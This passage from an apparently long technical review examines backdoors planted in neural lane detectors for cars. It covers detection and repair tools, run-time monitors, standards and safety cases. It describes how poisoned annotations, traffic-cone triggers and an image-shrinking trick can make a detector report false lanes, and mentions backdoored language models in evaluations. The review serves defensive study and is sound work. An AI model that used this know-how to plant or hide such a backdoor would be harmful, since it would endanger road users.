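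The programme normally included only infected networks whose backdoors worked reliably. When its evaluators tried the tools on question-answering networks with less reliable backdoors, the scores for separating clean from infected networks fell only slightly. On a small set of large language models, however, some tools that had scored perfectly did little better than guessing. Such a drop is a concern for lane detection, where a physical trigger may work only some of the time.

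A reconstructed trigger is more useful if a person can recognize it. The programme's evaluators built a tool called FEUD, which reconstructs a trigger, writes a short description of it and then uses an image generator to make it look more natural. They entered it in a competition on one infected ResNet-50 classifier with 16 different triggers. For each trigger, 100 people chose from eight options what the reconstruction showed. 85% recognized the fork and 88% the sandwich, but only 3% recognized the apple. If a similar tool produced a recognizable traffic cone from a lane detector, the developer could test the detector with real cones on a track.

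### Detection with continuous outputs

The gaze-estimation defence by Du and colleagues comes closest to what a lane detector needs, but its search for a constant output would miss an attack that shifts the lines. A natural change would be to look at how far the output moves. If f(x) is the set of lane positions for a clean image and f(x′) the set for the same image with a candidate trigger, the developer would search for a trigger that makes

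Var[f(x′) − f(x)]

small across many images, while requiring the average movement to be large. The second condition is necessary because a trigger that does nothing has a variance of zero. For a shift attack, the average movement then gives the distance the attacker chose, so the developer does not have to guess it. A rotation moves distant points further than near ones, so the search would have to compare movements at the same height in the image and allow for lines of different lengths.

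A weakness of this proposal is that painted lines and strong shadows can also move a clean detector's output consistently. The developer would therefore have to run the same search on networks known to be clean to measure how much movement is normal.

### SHARPEN: ranking layers, then neurons

Knowing which neurons are responsible for a backdoor should help most with repair. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, which chooses a small set of neurons and changes only their weights. It ranks neurons with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's result among its members according to what each one adds. Exact Shapley values would take far too long to calculate for a neural network, so SHARPEN approximates them.

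To find a backdoor, SHARPEN compares two copies of the network, one from before the attack and one from after it. Both receive the same triggered image. For each activation k in a layer, SHARPEN calculates its contribution to the output in the infected copy, Sᵢₙ꜀(k), and in the clean copy, S꜀ₗₑₐₙ(k). The layer's score is the average difference,

C = (1/M) Σₖ |Sᵢₙ꜀(k) − S꜀ₗₑₐₙ(k)|

where M is the number of activations in the layer. SHARPEN selects the layers with the highest scores, then the neurons within them whose contributions differ most. In one VGG-16 classifier, the two fully connected layers near the output scored highest.

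The repair tries many small changes to the selected weights. It scores each version of the network on the ASR, clean accuracy, how normal the network's activations remain and how small the changes are. It then draws the next batch of changes from around the best ones, taking into account which weights work well when changed together. This does not require gradients, the slopes that ordinary training follows to reduce the error.

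Sun and colleagues tested SHARPEN on three classifiers and three attacks. The table's post-repair figures are calculated from the relative changes they reported.

| Network and data | Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 97.3% | 0.9% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| | Blended pattern | 98.8% | 1.9% | 86.2% | 85.5% |
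| | WaNet | 94.5% | 1.0% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | BadNets | 99.4% | 0.1% | 86.9% | 93.0% |
| | Blended pattern | 99.9% | below 0.1% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| | WaNet | 92.8% | below 0.1% | 87.9% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | BadNets | 94.6% | 0.2% | 90.7% | 80.4% |
| | Blended pattern | 99.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% | 85.9% |
| | WaNet | 84.3% | 9.3% | 87.5% | 85.7% |

The repair worked very well on the two smaller datasets. On ImageNet, whose images are larger but still smaller than road images, it either left a noticeable backdoor or reduced clean accuracy by ten points. ResNet-18's accuracy rose substantially after the repair, but an untampered version of the network scored 99%, so the repair undid only part of the obvious damage from the poisoning.

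Sun and colleagues' comparison with other methods contains at least one error. It reports that a rival method, INNER, raised the accuracy of the infected ResNet-18 by 19.86% from 86.9%, which would take it above 100%. SHARPEN's largest reported lead in removing backdoors, 10.56 points over INNER, depends on that figure. The error overstates INNER's performance, so the true lead is probably larger.

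Sun and colleagues judged their choice of neurons by the outcome of the repair and did not compare it with a list of infected neurons. They included a control that the repair experiments in BDefects4NN lacked. On VGG-13 with BadNets, changing the top-ranked neurons lowered the ASR by 99%, while changing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.5%. Changing the top-ranked neurons can therefore disable the backdoor, though they may not be the infected ones.

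The main obstacle for a vehicle developer is that the method requires a clean copy of the same network, and a developer who has one could use it instead. The method makes more sense if the developer trained a clean network, updated it with road images from a new supplier and then found that the update had added a backdoor, because the older copy may perform worse on the new roads. The developer would also need images with the trigger.

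One advantage of SHARPEN for lane detection is that its repair step does not need gradients, so a developer could use it to reduce the rotation angle, or even the distance a simulated car strays from its lane. The localization step would still need a single number to explain, such as the horizontal position of one boundary.

### Faulty neurons in controllers

A controller's bad decision about steering, braking or accelerating may not matter until several seconds later. In *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) adapt DeepFault's counting method to account for this delay. Their tool, Tactical, evaluates the whole system instead of individual outputs.

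In the paper's example, a cruise control must never let the distance to the car in front fall below 10. If the distance first drops below 10 after 12 seconds of a test drive, Tactical marks the drive as failed and examines only those 12 seconds, because nothing the neurons did afterwards can have caused the failure. It then checks whether each neuron behaved in a chosen way, such as staying active for a long period or becoming active very quickly. Neurons that did this mostly in failed drives receive high suspiciousness scores.

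Lyu and colleagues tested eight such patterns on 3,504 faulty systems and report that Tactical can locate the faults. Because the researchers had inserted the faults into the controllers, Tactical's results, unlike SHARPEN's, could be checked against known fault locations. However, the faults represent badly adjusted neurons, not backdoors, and the controllers are fully connected networks that receive a few measurements such as speed and distance.

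Lyu and colleagues exclude perception networks because developers can test those in isolation. There is still good reason to test lane detectors as part of the whole system, because Sato and Chen found no significant relation between lane accuracy and how far a simulated car strayed. A developer could record the activations of a lane detector's neurons while a simulated car approaches two traffic cones, and count leaving the lane as a failure. As with DeepFault, this would reveal a backdoor only if the test drives included the trigger.

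### Removal without detection

Some methods try to remove a backdoor without first establishing that there is one. In *MISA*, Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) treat these as a separate category of defence and warn that they can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. If that loss of accuracy were small, a developer could apply such a method to every network from an outside supplier.

TrojAI turned to repair in its last year, with rounds on image classifiers and language models. Discarding an expensive network because it might contain a backdoor is often impractical, and Reese and colleagues cite the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues as one reason to consider repair when detection may be impossible. Two methods of correcting the weights, Selective Amnesia and ETF-FT, did well on a score that balances the ASR against clean accuracy. The programme still concluded that complete removal remains unsolved,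 because a defender can't be certain that the whole backdoor is gone.

Reese and colleagues describe distillation as one approach. The developer trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the suspect network's outputs on clean images. If none of those images contains the trigger, the student has little opportunity to learn the response to it. The paper's example is an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into features for other networks to use. Distillation should also work with lane positions, since it doesn't need classes. The student could still inherit a backdoor whose trigger resembles something in the clean images, so a mud trigger would be a greater risk than an odd arrangement of cones.

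A related defence starts from the poisoned data and trains one network to pick up the false association between trigger and label, then a second to learn features independent of the first. This requires control over training, so it would suit a developer who distrusts an annotation firm but not one who buys finished weights.

Researchers have published results on lane detectors only for simpler repairs, such as fine-tuning and pruning, which BadLANE and DBALD largely survived. A developer who doesn't have the trigger also can't measure whether a repair has worked.

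### Monitoring the network's reaction to an image

A monitor has one advantage over the methods above because it runs while the vehicle is driving, so its input includes the trigger if an attacker uses it.

MISA, a method by Kiourti and colleagues, calculates how much each pixel, or each value in an inner layer, contributed to the network's prediction for an image. If a small patch had an unusually large influence, MISA pastes it into 100 clean images and raises an alarm when the predictions for more than half of them change to the same class. In tests on classifiers, its score for separating triggered from clean images was 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

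On a lane detector, the equivalent would be to notice that an object in the next lane strongly affects the predicted boundary, paste that object into other road images and see whether the predicted lanes move there too. Testing those images is slow. Even a network that processes 300 images a second needs a third of a second for 100 of them, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 9 metres in that time. Du and colleagues reject run-time checks for gaze estimation because they require extra computing. The lane-detection check might be more useful after a drive, when it could give the developer the trigger that DeepFault and SHARPEN need.

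*AntidoteRT* (2022) describes rules that use patterns of active neurons to distinguish correct from incorrect predictions. When an image matches a pattern associated with the attack, the tool reports it and tries to correct the prediction. The conference version, *Rule-Based Runtime Mitigation Against Poison Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), covers image classifiers whose backdoors lead to one target class. The patterns only need to coincide with wrong predictions, so they are not a list of infected neurons. Correction is harder for lane detection, because the tool would have to supply a whole set of positions instead of choosing another class.

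TrojAI's evaluators found that a monitor can use all the activations in a layer at once. They used language models with known triggers. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations when the backdoor was inactive from the average when it was active. The more an input's activations point in the resulting direction, the more likely it is that the backdoor is active. Averaged over all the backdoors, the score at the best layer was 0.935 on the same scale as MISA's. The score usually stopped improving after the fourth of 32 layers, which roughly shows where the response to the trigger develops, but not which neurons are responsible.

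*Kill it with FIRE* (2026) uses such directions to correct a network's prediction at run time, without changing the weights. Correction would be valuable in a vehicle, because a moving car still needs a lane estimate after the monitor rejects an image.

### Checking the lanes themselves

*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) proposed a check that does not use the lane detector's internals. A second, much smaller network classifies each reported line as real or not.

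The check first fits a curve to the reported points. At each position along the curve, it takes a thin slice of the image at right angles to the curve, then stacks the slices into a small rectangular picture. A real lane line becomes a straight vertical stripe in that picture, even where the road bends. A three-layer network then classifies the line as real or fake. For training, Xu and colleagues took real lines from TuSimple and made fake ones that start on a real line but drift away from it further up the road.

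They tested it with LaneNet, a segmentation network, against slight changes across the whole image and against conspicuous patches. In some tests, the attacker also tried to fool the checking network.

| Attack | Fake lines missed | Real lines wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Slight changes to the whole image | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Same, also aimed at the check | 9.8% | 4.3% |
| Patch of fixed size | 0.5% | 3.9% |
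| Same, also aimed at the check | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Patch on the road, smaller with distance | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| Same, also aimed at the check | 2.3% | 4.5% |

The check takes about 3 milliseconds and slowed the whole system from 29.8 to 27 frames per second. False alarms are a bigger problem. At 27 frames per second, with two boundaries for the vehicle's own lane, flagging 5% of real lines means two to three false alarms every second. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would still leave about one every two seconds, and would raise the share of missed fakes to 16% for the first attack in the table and to 50% when the attacker also targets the check. A developer could require several alarms in a row, but errors in successive frames are likely to be related.

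These were all adversarial attacks on an untampered detector. The same check should work against some backdoors, because it does not depend on why a line is wrong. Han and colleagues' cone attack bends a boundary into the next lane, which is very close to the fakes used in training. A line that BadLANE has moved 60 pixels sideways should also look wrong, since there is usually only road surface beneath it, although training did not include parallel shifts. If the attack makes lanes disappear, the check has nothing to examine. Xu and colleagues exclude such cases because missing lanes already alert the vehicle to a problem.

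CULane would be a harder test than TuSimple, because the check could easily mistake its correct lines without visible paint for fakes.

The checking network also needs its own training data. If the developer takes examples of real lines from the poisoned dataset, the network will learn to treat some of the attacker's lines as real. Training it on a dataset from another supplier would avoid this. Xu and colleagues suggest separate datasets as future work, though their aim is to test how well the check transfers.

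Even a correct alarm doesn't locate the real lane. Xu and colleagues don't specify what the vehicle should do next, which depends on its other sources of information.

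## What a hidden backdoor means for the safety case of a vehicle

A developer who can neither locate a backdoor nor rule one out still has to convince an approval authority that the car is safe, usually with a safety case. A safety case divides a broad claim, such as that the vehicle stays in its lane on motorways, into narrower claims and attaches evidence to each. For machine-learning components, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists data quality assessments, robustness evaluations and performance figures under diverse conditions as suitable evidence. A backdoored lane detector could pass all of these if the data checks miss the poisoned images and none of the tests includes the trigger.

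### Which standard covers a backdoor

The documents that matter most for a lane-keeping function are four international standards and two regulations from the United Nations forum that sets common rules for vehicles.

| Document | Main concern | Relevance to training data and weights |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electronics and software | Nothing specific to training data |
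| ISO 21448 | Hazards when nothing is broken but performance falls short, for example on faded markings | Development and tests should cover the conditions of use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components | A managed lifecycle for datasets |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering | Threat analysis that includes suppliers, but no method for checking a dataset |
| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of a manufacturer's cybersecurity management | The manufacturer must manage risks from suppliers |
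| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping without constant supervision | Tests of the whole function, with tampering left to Regulation 155 |

A backdoor doesn't fit neatly into any of the vehicle safety and cybersecurity standards. The chip works and the program calculates exactly what the weights specify, so nothing is broken in the ordinary sense. The weights could be considered a fault introduced during development, which would bring them under ISO 26262, but reviewing requirements and code reveals little about millions of learned numbers. ISO 21448 covers networks that perform badly in unusual conditions, but leaves deliberate attacks to the cybersecurity standards. Those standards cover a dishonest annotation firm, because it is a supplier, but they also let a manufacturer accept a risk it rates as low. The protection they give therefore depends largely on how realistic the manufacturer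 thinks such an attack is.

The most relevant of the six is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It applies to safety-related AI in series-production vehicles and covers undesired behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies", a term that fairly describes a false lane. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the standard requires developers to link every AI safety requirement to a dataset requirement and to analyse datasets for shortcomings that could affect safety.

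In practice, reviewers doing such an analysis look mainly for accidental gaps. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a dataset must contain 10,000 fully annotated images. Reviewers check that this requirement is unambiguous, that it traces back to a requirement on the AI system and that 10,000 images are enough to represent the intended driving conditions. Suppose 100 of those images show two traffic cones and have lane annotations that bend the wrong way. The dataset is still complete, traceable and representative, and only someone who compares the annotations with the road in the images will notice the error.

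The way the standards divide the work could also hide the clean-annotation attack of 2022, in which shrinking an image turns it into a different picture. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model, while ISO 26262 covers a pre-processing step that doesn't use AI, even when it is part of the AI system. Image-shrinking code is such a step. One team could approve the full-size images and another the shrinking code, and both would be right, because the harmful picture appears only when the code shrinks those images.

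Practice also lags behind the standard. The 2025 survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* found that the automotive sector had not yet adopted the data-driven assurance processes that are becoming common in AI standards. ISO has listed the standard itself, ISO/PAS 8800, for revision since February 2026.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The core of their submission is a documented safety case, which must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver,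 according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The rules are not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the text will become UN Regulation 185 at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect after about a month. The United States, Canada and China belong to a separate agreement that lets each country decide whether to adopt a parallel set of rules. China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

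Authorities will audit whether a manufacturer's scenarios cover all reasonably foreseeable conditions. Traffic cones are foreseeable, but a reasonable list would leave out a detail like one upright cone beside one lying on its side, close to a lane boundary. Han and colleagues chose this arrangement for that reason.

It is also unclear how an authority would judge the evidence about training. In proposing a UN working group on AI in 2025, the United Kingdom and Germany stated that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how AI features are developed (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*). The group's first consolidated draft lists data poisoning as a risk in data management, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2026 the group asked for another year to finish the document, which will be non-binding guidance.

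The new rules also exclude driver assistance, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. They begin at Level 3, where the driver may look away from the road in some situations. At Level 2, the car steers but the driver must supervise. These systems have had their own rules since September 2024, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Separate lane detectors are probably most common in driver assistance, so the strictest requirements for a safety case won't apply to many of the cars in which a backdoor of this kind could matter.

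### No failures in 2,782 images

Suppose a developer tests a lane detector on 2,782 images, the size of the TuSimple test set, and it makes no serious error. If its true failure rate on such images is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁷⁸². The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

(1 − p)²⁷⁸² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2782) ≈ 0.11%

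For large tests, this is close to 3 divided by the number of images. The calculation assumes that the images are independent and typical of the roads where the car will drive, which is optimistic for a set of clear US highway scenes.

Even for ordinary driving, 0.11% isn't a strong guarantee. If the camera takes 20 pictures a second, the network could make an error about every 46 seconds and still be consistent with the test. Isolated errors matter less than this rate suggests because the system combines successive images, but the natural way to strengthen the guarantee is to test on more data.

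More data does not help in the same way against a backdoor. Let q be the share of images that contain the trigger. The overall failure rate is then

P(failure) = q · P(failure with trigger) + (1 − q) · P(failure without trigger)

In the test set q, the chance that the trigger is present, is zero, so the test measures only the last factor, the failure rate without the trigger. The result is the same whether the network has no backdoor or one that works 90% of the time. If the trigger appears by chance in one of every 10 million ordinary images, the developer needs about 30 million images for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger. But on a road where an attacker has set out the cones, q is close to 1 for every passing car while the cones are in view. Random sampling can't estimate q, however large the sample, because the attacker sets it.

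*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as an error rate, and argues that this has not happened for Level 3 systems. Even with such a target, a backdoored network could meet it, because the trigger is so rare in ordinary driving that it barely affects the average.

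A developer can test for triggers by inserting objects into road images. With 200 roadside objects, each either upright or on its side, placing every possible pair in two of ten positions makes about 7 million images. A detector running at 300 frames a second could process them in under seven hours, although rendering them would take longer. Such a test might well find the two cones. It would miss a patch of mud or any object that isn't on the list, so it supports a claim only about those 200 objects. It is still easy to run, and more informative than testing another million ordinary images.

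### From a false lane to the steering wheel

A false lane is dangerous only if it affects the steering. No published study has tested a backdoored lane detector over many simulated journeys at road speed and counted the crashes. The closest evidence comes from closed-loop tests, in which the car's movement changes what its camera records next, but those tests examined other failures.

Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) traced one such failure through an older version of openpilot in simulation. They caused it with the same kind of misleading road patch used by Sato and Chen, who were also on this team. Openpilot's network carried information over from earlier images, which steadied its output, and gave each lane line a confidence score. The planner then blended the lane lines with a separately predicted driving path, relying more on the path when confidence was lower. A controller turned the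 result into a steering angle, within limits on how fast the wheel could turn.

Confidence in both lane lines fell sharply before the car reached the patch and before it began to drift. As designed, the planner then relied more on the predicted path, but the same network produced that path, and it was bent as well. The car moved more than a metre sideways, into the opposite lane, and returned only after passing the patch.

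Liang and colleagues suggest using the drop in confidence as an alarm, but this would probably be less useful against a backdoor. A poisoned network has been trained to output the false lane, so it may assign that lane as much confidence as a real one. A planner of this design would then follow the false lane closely.

The trigger also has to stay in view long enough to move the car out of its lane. Suppose it works from 30 metres away until 7 metres, a stretch the car covers in 0.83 seconds at 100 km/h. A sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² over that time moves the car about 0.7 metres, just short of the 0.735 metres that Sato and Chen count as touching the line. But the car is still drifting sideways at 1.7 metres a second, and stopping the drift at the same rate takes another 0.7 metres. The car therefore ends up across the line even though the network recovered when the trigger went out of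 view. Slower steering would reduce the distance, and a row of triggers would increase it.

The safety case also depends on the type of false output. *Highway Hijackers*, by Blazevic, Toch and Basic, tested four lane detectors in a simulated car at up to 100 km/h, with a misleading patch on the road. The car brakes if it detects no lanes.

| Network | Attacks counted as successful | Average sideways deviation in those runs |
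|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 0.00 m |
| RESA | 67% | 1.64 m |
| SCNN | 48% | 0.06 m |
| ERFNet | 21% | 2.71 m |

The car never left its lane when it used the network on which attacks succeeded most often. In every successful attack on ResNet-50 and SCNN, the car stopped because the patch had made the lane lines disappear from the network's output. ERFNet resisted most attacks, but the car went furthest off course when one succeeded. A backdoor that makes lanes disappear might therefore leave a car stationary on a motorway, while one that shifts them could steer it into traffic.

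Vehicles also have safety checks between the network and the wheels. Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues tested openpilot's checks in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* by corrupting a single weight in its network for each simulated drive. When they chose the weight at random, the car got into a hazardous situation in 2.6% of drives and handed control to the driver in 21.4%. When they chose from the network's 50 most important weights, hazards rose to 22.7% but handovers fell slightly, to 18.3%.

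The most common alert after a random error meant that the controller could find no feasible path. Checks like this catch output that makes no physical sense. A lane that bends gently to the left is feasible, so these checks would not catch a backdoor that produces one.

Fewer than 1% of the openpilot drives ended in a crash, a low rate that Schmedding and colleagues attribute largely to the driver taking over. They ran the same kind of test on a driverless research system with no alerts or safety checks. Every hazard in that test led to a crash, and up to 14% of drives crashed.

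### The case that the threat is overstated

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor needs access to the training data or the weights months or years before the car is on the road. The attack then depends on the developer keeping the poisoned images, not replacing the network and still using a separate lane detector. After that, somebody has to put the trigger in front of the right car. Few criminals have access to both the training process and the car's surroundings, and a hostile state with both may prefer a target where success is more certain.

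There are also easier ways to mislead a car than planting a backdoor. The white line that Sato and Chen drew on a simulated road usually worked against an untampered LaneATT, and it required no access to the supply chain. They also describe earlier work in which researchers used a few small stickers on the road to steer a Tesla Model S towards the neighbouring lane, but that test took place at an intersection without lane lines, where lane centring isn't meant to operate. Sato and Chen disagree with the common view that such attacks are too hard to carry out in practice.

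Many vehicles also have other sources of information about the lane. A detailed map shows where it runs, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) can detect kerbs and barriers, and the positions of other vehicles roughly indicate it. Robotaxis, which have no driver to intervene, usually carry several kinds of sensor. In driver-assistance systems, a person is supposed to be watching the road.

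All published backdoors in lane detectors come from researchers' own experiments, none of which involved a car in public use. There is a reasonable case that developers should spend their limited time on faded markings, roadworks and low sun, which cause errors every day. In a cybersecurity risk assessment, an attack with low feasibility can be an acceptable risk even if its consequences are severe.

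### Cars with one camera and a driver

The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because public records can't show how often attacks happen if nobody would recognize one. After a crash caused by a backdoor, investigators would find that the lane detector had misread a road near some traffic cones, which looks like an ordinary perception error. They would have no reason to suspect tampering unless they had saved the camera images and tested the network on them.

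Unlike a painted line, a backdoor from a single poisoned dataset could affect every vehicle that runs the resulting network, and its trigger can be an object that is legal to carry and takes seconds to remove. Openpilot alone supports more than 250 car models, according to Schmedding and colleagues. The difficulty of getting access therefore has to be weighed against the number of cars that one successful attack could affect.

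The vehicle's map and other sensors protect against the backdoor less than their number suggests. A map is least reliable where the road layout has temporarily changed, so a sensible planner may give more weight to the camera when it detects traffic cones, which are also the backdoor's trigger. Radar doesn't detect painted lane markings. Lidar should keep the car from hitting a barrier, but if the backdoor shifts the detected lane into an empty neighbouring lane, there is no obstacle for lidar to detect until another vehicle arrives.

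Many cars with lane keeping have no lidar or detailed map, so the driver is the only independent check. Sato and Chen allowed 2.5 seconds for an attack, which is an average driver's reaction time. Within that limit, the road patch pushed the car to the lane line in the intended direction in 75% to 78% of scenarios for three of the four detectors. A driver holding the wheel may react faster, but one who trusts the system after a year without errors may react more slowly.

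The objection is strongest for a robotaxi with several independent sensors and weakest for an ordinary car with one camera. The UN's new safety-case rules apply to the first kind of vehicle, so the scrutiny falls on the less exposed vehicles. The effort of checking for a backdoor is not by itself a reason to ignore the threat, because some of the available checks take only a few hours.

### Evidence a developer can offer without localization

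No current evidence supports the claim that a lane detector contains no backdoor. A developer can defend the weaker claims that a backdoor would have been difficult to plant and that, if the network detected a false lane for any reason, something would correct the error before the car left its lane. The first claim depends on how the network was made, and the second on the rest of the vehicle.

Data provenance is a record of who collected and annotated each image, which version of the dataset each network was trained on, and whether any file changed in between. If the developer has a trustworthy original to compare against, cryptographic fingerprints of the files make later tampering easy to detect, including in a copy of a public dataset. Fingerprints don't help if the images were already poisoned when the supplier delivered them, but the record lets a developer who finds one bad image trace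 the rest of that supplier's work and every network trained on it. The record should also cover starting weights, which developers often download without much thought.

Annotation audits look for poisoned images in the training set. The smallest attack of 2022 used 20 poisoned images, and a developer would have to check about 500 images at random to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. At 30 seconds an image, that would take just over four hours, while checking the entire set would take 30. If a set of a million images contained only 20 poisoned ones, the developer would have to check about 139,000 for the same chance. Nobody has established whether 20 would be enough to plant a backdoor in a network trained on a set that large.

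For large datasets, a developer could train a second detector on a small, carefully checked set and have it flag every annotation that differs strongly from its own prediction. This should catch lines shifted by 60 pixels, but it will also flag many annotations that nobody tampered with. Reviewers also have to look at the images after they have been shrunk for the network, or they will miss the clean-annotation attack. Neither check would detect a backdoor that was already in the starting weights.

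**Retraining from trusted data** is the most thorough remedy. Unlike fine-tuning, which left most of BadLANE and DBALD in place, it starts with new weights, so nothing carries over from the suspect network. It works only if the data, any pre-trained layers and the training software are all trustworthy. The trusted dataset is smaller, which may make the detector worse on difficult roads, and the new network can still have natural backdoors, which nobody planted. A UN working document summarized by GlobalAutoRegs also treats a retrained network as a new version, which must be validated and assessed again before the manufacturer can send it to cars.

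**Independent channels** give a second estimate of where the lane is, which protects against false lanes from any cause, including those no audit would find, as long as the two estimates don't fail together. Using a different type of network isn't enough, because two networks trained on the same data could learn the same backdoor. The poisoned images of 2022 worked on all four families of detector. Different networks can also fail together without poisoning. In Sato and Chen's tests, road patches computed for LaneATT pushed the car off course in 88% to 93% of scenarios with the other three detectors. The second channel should have its own data supplier and starting weights or, better, use a different principle, such as lidar measurements of the kerb.

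A disagreement between two channels shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the developer must also show what the car does next. China's new standard requires a Level 3 car to stop at the roadside if its driver doesn't take over, or within its current lane if a severe failure makes that unsafe. A car that can no longer rely on its detected lane lines may be unable to locate that lane. It would have to follow its last reliable path while slowing down, and the safety case should include tests of this.

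**Limits on the network's internal values** are easier to add. Schmedding and colleagues tested a method called Ranger, which records the normal range of activations in a network and truncates any value outside it. For two of the corrupted weights, one early and one deep in the driverless system's network, Ranger reduced crashes from 100% of drives to none. For two near the output, it made little difference. Ranger might weaken a backdoor that depends on an unusually strong activation, even if no one knows which neuron produces it. However, attackers can keep activations within the normal range, and the tests used random errors, not backdoors.

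The new UN rules will require automated vehicles to be monitored after sale and to carry a device that records safety-relevant data. Monitoring can reveal an accidental trigger, such as mud on a lens, because many cars will have the same unexplained error. It is much less likely to reveal a trigger that an attacker has used only once. In both cases, identifying the trigger depends heavily on what the device stores. A record of when and where the car left its lane shows that something went wrong. If the device also stores the camera images from the preceding few seconds, an engineer could remove a suspected trigger, such as traffic cones, from the images, run the network again and see whether the detected lane moves back.
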